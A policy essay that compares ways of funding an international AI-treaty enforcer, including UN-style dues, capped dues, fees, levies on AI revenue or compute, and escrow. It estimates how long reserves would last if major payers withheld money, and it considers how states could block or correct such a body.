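A world AI enforcer with a secure income could buy its own equipment and hire its own inspectors, instead of borrowing them from the companies and governments it inspects. It could raise that income in six main ways: UN-style dues, dues with a low cap on any one member's share, earmarked gifts, fees charged to the parties it inspects, a levy on AI companies or computing power, and an endowment or other money paid in advance.

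Existing bodies provide evidence about most of these designs, though none of them polices AI. In the table, "inferred" marks a judgement that follows from a design's rules and has no close precedent. One of the cases, the Oversight Board, is a panel that hears appeals against Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It is not an international organisation, and Meta funds it through a trust.

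| Design | Who can stop the money | Who can steer it | Who can audit it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-style dues | Any large payer, by breaking its obligation | All members, voting on the budget | Auditors chosen by members | The UN in 2025 and 2026 |
| Dues capped at 10% | Several large payers acting together (inferred) | All members, voting on the budget | Auditors chosen by members | None (the UN's ceiling is 22%) |
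| Earmarked gifts | Each donor, without breaking any rule | Each donor, through its terms | Members' auditors, and donors through reports | World Health Organization |
| Charges on inspected parties | Each inspected party, by not paying | Members, who set the charges, and payers who dispute them | Members' auditors | Chemical weapons inspectorate |
| Levy on AI companies or computing power | The companies' home governments (inferred) | Members, who set the rate | Members' auditors, with tax offices checking the companies (inferred) | Coal and Steel Community |
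| Endowment or prepaid escrow | Nobody until it runs out, except states that can freeze it (inferred) | Trustees, under the founding terms (inferred) | Outside auditors named in the founding terms (inferred) | Meta's Oversight Board |

A payer that can withhold its money has little leverage if the enforcer can operate for a long time without it. How long the enforcer can do so depends on the payer's share of the funding and the enforcer's savings.

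### How long a reserve would last

Suppose the enforcer spends $600 million a year, or $50 million a month, and has a reserve of *R* million dollars. If a payer that owes a share *s* of the budget stops paying, the enforcer loses 50*s* million dollars a month, so its reserve lasts *R*/(50*s*) months.

The next table uses a reserve of $100 million, enough to cover two months of the enforcer's spending. In 2025, the UN's Working Capital Fund could cover less than one month of the UN's spending.

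| Who stops paying | Monthly loss | How long $100 million lasts | Reserve needed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payer with 22% | $11 million | 9 months | $264 million |
| Two payers, with 22% and 20% | $21 million | Under 5 months | $504 million |
| One payer capped at 10% | $5 million | 20 months | $120 million |
| Two payers capped at 10% | $10 million | 10 months | $240 million |
| One of two equal payers | $25 million | 4 months | $600 million |

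The last row is close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would fund its inspectorate from dues paid by the members of its Executive Council, initially only the United States and China. The Council would decide how much each member pays. If the two countries split the bill equally, either one could exhaust the reserve in four months by withholding its dues.

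The formula assumes that the other members pay in equal monthly instalments and that the enforcer keeps spending at the same rate. If every member except the United States and China instead paid a full year's dues in January, the enforcer would start the year with $448 million, including its reserve, and could operate until late September. At the UN in 2026, large payments from both countries arrived in September. An enforcer whose smaller members paid promptly could therefore survive delays like these, but not a refusal to pay.

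If the enforcer also cut its costs by 10%, its reserve would last nearly 17 months without the 22% payer, and about six months without the two largest payers. But managers tend to cut whatever they can most easily postpone. At the chemical weapons inspectorate, that was the inspection of commercial plants. At an AI enforcer, it might be surprise visits to undeclared sites, which a cheating government most wants to avoid.

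A reserve of $504 million would replace two years of contributions from the United States and China. To build it over five years, members would have to pay about 17% more than the budget each year. The United States and China would have to supply 42% of the extra, even though the reserve would mainly protect the enforcer from them.

### Dues, with and without a cap

The main weakness of UN-style dues is that the two largest payers would also have the most AI to inspect. Capping each country's share at 10%, as Olof Palme proposed for the UN in 1985, would make the reserve in the example last more than twice as long. It would also shift $132 million a year in dues from the United States and China to everyone else. Other governments could reasonably object to paying more to inspect data centres in two countries whose companies earn most of the profits from AI.

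The best argument for charging every member is that an uncontrolled AI system could harm people in any country, so every government benefits from the inspections, though this may not persuade a finance ministry. Members could cap dues and also charge data centre owners for inspections, so that countries with the largest AI industries paid more overall. But the owners' home governments might then block the charges, which would weaken the cap's protection against influence by large funders.

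The draft treaty takes the opposite approach and has the two largest AI powers both fund and control the enforcer. The Executive Council adopts the budget by consensus, so either country could block funding by voting no, without defaulting on any payment. The treaty's article on the Council contains no fallback budget for a year when the two disagree.

The consensus rule would give the inspectorate's director-general some protection. The Council can apparently recall the director-general only if both countries agree, so the United States would need China's help to repeat its 2002 campaign against José Bustani, the first head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. But the director-general serves a four-year term and needs the Council's agreement to serve four more, so anyone who hopes for a second term has to avoid angering either government.

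The draft uses this structure because no agreement would work without both countries. It also lets each country use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. A government that could still monitor its rival this way would lose less if the joint inspectorate closed. That makes the arrangement safer for both governments, but it also makes it easier for either one to stop paying.

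### Gifts, and charges on the inspected

Earmarked gifts would give the enforcer the least independence. If they made up 30% of the example budget, donors could withdraw $180 million a year without breaking any rule, and the reserve would last less than seven months. The enforcer could still accept gifts for work that does not involve judging anyone, such as training officials in countries with no large data centres.

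Charging the inspected parties looks fairer, and there is more experience with it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, examine how to pay for independent checks on AI inside one country. They begin with the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one could go to another, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

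Data centre owners could not choose a different enforcer, so an international enforcer would not have to compete for customers. It would still face the same problem as the chemical weapons inspectorate, where states with weapons disputed the cost of inspections and paid late.

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make companies pay into a common fund in advance. A separate administrator would collect the money and assign the evaluators, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run the fund. A public body would approve the fund's fees and budget, and outside auditors would check its accounts every year.

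The main model for this design is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American companies. The law requires companies and stockbrokers to pay its fees, a company that refuses faces legal action, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget. This works because one government enforces payment. A world AI enforcer would need every member to pass a similar law and apply it to its own companies. If the United States or China declined, the enforcer would have no court in which to collect fees from that country's companies. This last point is an inference, but the oil spill funds have had a similar difficulty in countries that do not report which companies receive oil.

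Separating fee collection from inspection could work internationally too. Inspectors who do not know which companies have paid cannot favour them. A flat annual charge for each site would also be better than a charge for each visit, because the enforcer would earn nothing extra by visiting a cooperative owner more often. A charge for each site would give owners a reason not to declare one, but an owner hiding a dangerous training run would already have a reason not to.

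Payers can also gain influence when governments have to renew the fees. Under a 1992 law, drug companies help pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates targets with the industry, including how fast it will review drugs. Companies therefore have a say in how long reviewers spend on drugs, though they do not decide which ones are approved. An AI developer would probably want a similar promise about speed from an enforcer.

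### A levy on AI companies or computing power

Unlike an inspection charge, a levy depends on the size of a company's business rather than the cost of checking it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) discuss several things a government could tax, including profits, computing power and tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes).

A charge on the tokens that customers use would not cover the training of new models, which is the activity an enforcer most needs to watch. A charge on rented computing power would cover training, but a company with its own data centres could avoid it unless the levy also applied to internal use. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move computing to places with lower taxes. A levy in every member country would solve most of that problem, since companies could then escape it only by moving to countries that had refused to join.

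An enforcer that limits training would already have to count chips, so it would have much of the information it needed to bill their owners. But a company would then save money on every chip it hid. A levy on revenue avoids this, because a company's audited accounts already record what it earns. The levy would raise nothing from a secret project that sold nothing, but it can still pay for the search for such projects.

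Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, *Fortune*). At 0.5% of revenue, a rate chosen only for illustration, the levy would have raised $85 million from the company that quarter. Four such quarters would bring in $340 million, more than half of the enforcer's budget.

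Anthropic could have afforded the cost without passing it on to customers. Its operating loss for the quarter would have grown from $567 million to $652 million. By comparison, price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth from the previous quarter by about $600 million.

The same rate would have raised only $7 million from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, when its revenue was $1.4 billion. Income that can grow twelvefold in a year can also fall quickly, and an enforcer that hired inspectors based on one good year might have to dismiss them the next.

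The enforcer would also gain a financial interest in the growth of the industry. Every additional $1 billion in AI revenue would bring it $5 million. If it made companies withdraw models that earned $20 billion a year, it would lose $100 million, a sixth of its budget. This would matter even without bribery if its finance department listed strict limits on AI among the risks to next year's budget. This is an inference, as it was for the World Intellectual Property Organization and its patent fees.

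Members could remove this interest by fixing the enforcer's total income and dividing the bill among AI companies, as the oil spill funds do among their contributors. If AI companies had a combined revenue of $200 billion a year, a budget of $600 million would require a levy of 0.3%. If the enforcer's limits halved that revenue, the rate would double and the budget would stay the same. But the levy would fail if the limits closed most of the industry, because the enforcer would still have to watch for secret training and few companies would be left to pay for it.

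Companies might also come to think that paying the levy gives them permission to exceed a limit. Faivre and Cen describe this as a general danger of taxing harmful conduct. The enforcer's treaty would have to make clear that payment never gives that permission.

### How a home government could block a levy

A government could block an AI levy by telling its companies not to pay, which the companies might welcome.

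The United States has already created this power for another industry. In 2012 the European Union began applying its emissions trading system to flights to and from its airports, including those of American airlines. Congress responded with the *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012), which requires the transportation secretary to prohibit American airlines from taking part. Under the Senate's text in the Congressional Record (2012), the ban applies when the secretary finds it in the public interest, after considering the effects on consumers and airlines, among other things.

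The law never had a real test, because two weeks before President Obama signed it, the EU announced that it would suspend the charge for flights to and from places outside Europe. China, India and Russia had also objected, so American pressure was only part of the cause. But a similar law would force an AI company to break either its own country's rules or the enforcer's, and its own country could send its managers to prison.

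A low rate would probably not win American consent. Zaritsky and Patrick's *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (2026) says the proposed shipping charge would cost about $15 per American a year by 2030. It argues that the United States objects less to taxing shipping than to a tax that its own Treasury neither collects nor spends. President Trump has said that "while I am president, there will be no global taxes". MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States has instead proposed a voluntary reward scheme for cleaner fuels.

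A levy would also make the enforcer more dependent on the United States than dues would. If each country's companies paid in proportion to computing power, an American ban on payment would cost the enforcer about 75% of its income, or $37.5 million a month. Its $100 million reserve would then last less than three months, compared with nine under UN-style dues.

Governments could collect the levy from their own companies and pass it on. Congress would probably accept this more easily, but a government that collects the money can also keep it, so the enforcer would again depend on something very like dues. The European Coal and Steel Community collected its levy directly because six governments had agreed to let it enforce payment in their national courts. An AI levy would be a strong design if the United States and China both agreed to let the enforcer do the same, but a weak one if either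 refused.

### Paying in advance

An endowment is a sum that an institution invests to fund itself from the returns. To earn $600 million a year, the enforcer would need $15 billion at a 4% return or $20 billion at 3%. These must be returns after inflation, or the enforcer's income would buy fewer inspections every year.

The endowment would be smaller than Anthropic's revenue for a single quarter, so the main obstacle is political. On the UN scale, the United States would have to pay $3.3 billion at the start and then give up most of its financial leverage. Even full funding would not guarantee the enforcer's income. If markets fell by 20%, a 4% yield on the remainder would produce only $480 million.

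Escrow is cheaper. Members would pay several years' dues to a third party, which would release the money on a fixed schedule. Five years of the example budget would come to $3 billion, of which the United States would owe $660 million and China $600 million.

Meta's Oversight Board is the nearest case to an enforcer funded through escrow. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta put $130 million into a trust for the first six years and cannot take it back. The trust also holds the Board members' contracts, which nobody can end without the trustees' consent, so Meta cannot punish a ruling by dismissing the member who wrote it. But the Board still needs periodic top-ups from Meta to continue. If an enforcer's escrow ran out on a known date, its officials could start out bold and grow more cautious as that date approached.

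Members could avoid this by topping up the escrow every year, so that it always held two years of dues. A payer could still stop, but the enforcer would have two years to find other money or persuade the payer to return. The American and Chinese shares of this escrow would come to $504 million, the same sum the enforcer would otherwise need in its own reserve. The escrow is better than a reserve because the payers who might default supply that money themselves, but this also makes it harder to negotiate.

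The country where the enforcer keeps its money could freeze it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. An enforcer could spread its accounts over several countries and currencies, though no large financial centre is entirely beyond the reach of American sanctions.

Of the six designs, capped dues with two years' dues paid into escrow would probably give the enforcer the most protection from a single government. Two payers at 10% each would have to withhold their dues for almost three years to exhaust both the escrow and the $100 million reserve. Members would have to raise $1.2 billion for the escrow at the start. No international body has used this combination, so the judgement rests on arithmetic and on how each part has worked separately.

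### Correcting an enforcer that nobody can defund

The main objection to protecting the enforcer's funding in these ways is that it could shield a bad enforcer. The Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations* defends threatening to cut funding as a way to make an irresponsible organisation reform. Such threats have sometimes worked, as when Congress used one to help get the World Bank to create a complaints panel.

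The objection is stronger for an AI enforcer than for most UN bodies, because the enforcer could order companies to stop profitable work. It could set a limit in the wrong place, leak a company's secrets, or come under the influence of one government. The draft treaty bans training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations and describes its own numbers as guesses that need further study. It also predicts that models trained within that limit will become more capable as methods improve. An enforcer could therefore be too strict one year and too lax a few years later, and would need critics who could make it change.

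But withholding money is a poor way to correct such mistakes. It stops good inspections along with bad ones, and the government most likely to do it may be one that inspectors have just caught. The Heritage Foundation's own paper quotes the legal scholar Benjamin Cohen, who attended the 1944 conference that laid the groundwork for the UN. Cohen feared that small states would misuse their votes, but he considered the "irresponsible withholding of contributions" by great powers an equal danger.

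Members could instead keep control of the enforcer through rules that do not depend on who pays. They could fix its budget for several years at a time, so that no single finding could affect the next payment. If they failed to agree on a new budget, the old one would continue, as happens with the European Union's seven-year spending plans. A government would then gain little by blocking a vote, but the enforcer would also keep its funding even if most members wanted to shrink it.

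The voting rule therefore matters as much as the length of the budget period. Suppose the enforcer used the UN scale of contributions and, like the Global Environment Facility, required budgets to be approved by 60% of countries and by countries paying 60% of the money. Neither the United States nor China could block a budget alone, but together they could, because they pay 42%. With a 10% cap on each country's share, they would also need roughly the next three largest payers. Members could also let a simple majority cut the budget by a limited amount each year, perhaps 10%, while requiring the larger majority for an increase. A broad group of dissatisfied governments could then shrink the enforcer gradually, but no single government could close it.

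Outside auditors can check whether the enforcer wasted money. The UN's outside auditors are the heads of three countries' national audit offices, and the General Assembly chooses the countries. An AI enforcer's auditors would need secure access to confidential files. They would also need a budget that the enforcer could not cut, to avoid the position of the UN's internal auditors, who once had to ask for money from the programmes they audited.

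To check whether inspectors were right about a training run, which an audit of the accounts would not show, Kalkar and colleagues suggest a protected reserve to pay for repeat tests. Neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto these tests. A company that disputed a finding could have a second team examine the same evidence. Repeat tests would correct particular errors much faster than a budget cut. They would work less well if both teams used the same mistaken method, which is a real possibility while few people know how to test advanced models.

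Spending limits address a different danger, that a rich enforcer might start doing things nobody asked for. The treaty could, for example, forbid it to run its own frontier research and require it to return any surplus above an agreed reserve. It should return only money it has received, unlike the UN, whose old credit rule made it return money that had never arrived.

Expiry dates are useful for limiting an institution's powers but dangerous when they apply to the institution itself. Under the draft treaty, the director-general could tighten some limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This lets the enforcer act quickly but makes it justify its action soon afterwards. A single Council member can veto these emergency limits, so the United States or China could cancel a restriction aimed at its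 own companies. If the whole enforcer expired every five years, a government that wanted to end inspections would only have to block the renewal.

These rules would protect the enforcer's income, but members would lose a useful form of pressure. A single legislature can sometimes use its funding to force action on a problem that other governments prefer to ignore, as Congress did at the World Bank, where a majority vote might never have fixed it. The loss is probably worth accepting for an AI enforcer, because the governments best able to apply this pressure also have the most to hide. For a body that only gave out development money, keeping the pressure could easily be the better choice.

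### What no funding design prevents

A government can leave a treaty, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. The size of the nuclear inspectorate's budget made no difference. An AI treaty could make a departing member forfeit its prepaid dues, but the sum would be too small to matter. The American share of a five-year escrow would be $660 million, while Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

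A government can also stay in the treaty but restrict inspectors' access, as Iran has done with nuclear inspectors since 2021. The enforcer would still have its staff and instruments, but it would have to rely on satellite pictures, power consumption, chip sales and informants. These might show that a data centre was busy but not what it was training.

Funding also cannot give an enforcer the power to make states comply. Under the draft treaty, inspectors try to detect secret violations but cannot stop open ones. Member states would respond to those, starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about export controls on AI chips, which only states can apply, not an international inspectorate. If the United States openly broke the limits, an enforcer with complete financial independence could report it, but other governments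 would have to decide whether to confront the country that designs most of the world's AI chips.

States can also put pressure on the enforcer's staff. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court. The United States has never been a member of the court and pays it no dues, so changing how the court is funded would not have removed this threat.

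If the United States and China both left, the enforcer would no longer be able to monitor about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, however large its savings. Savings would still help if the two countries came back, because an enforcer that had kept paying its inspectors could send them in within weeks. The UN's inquiry in eastern Congo, by contrast, waited sixteen months for its first staff.
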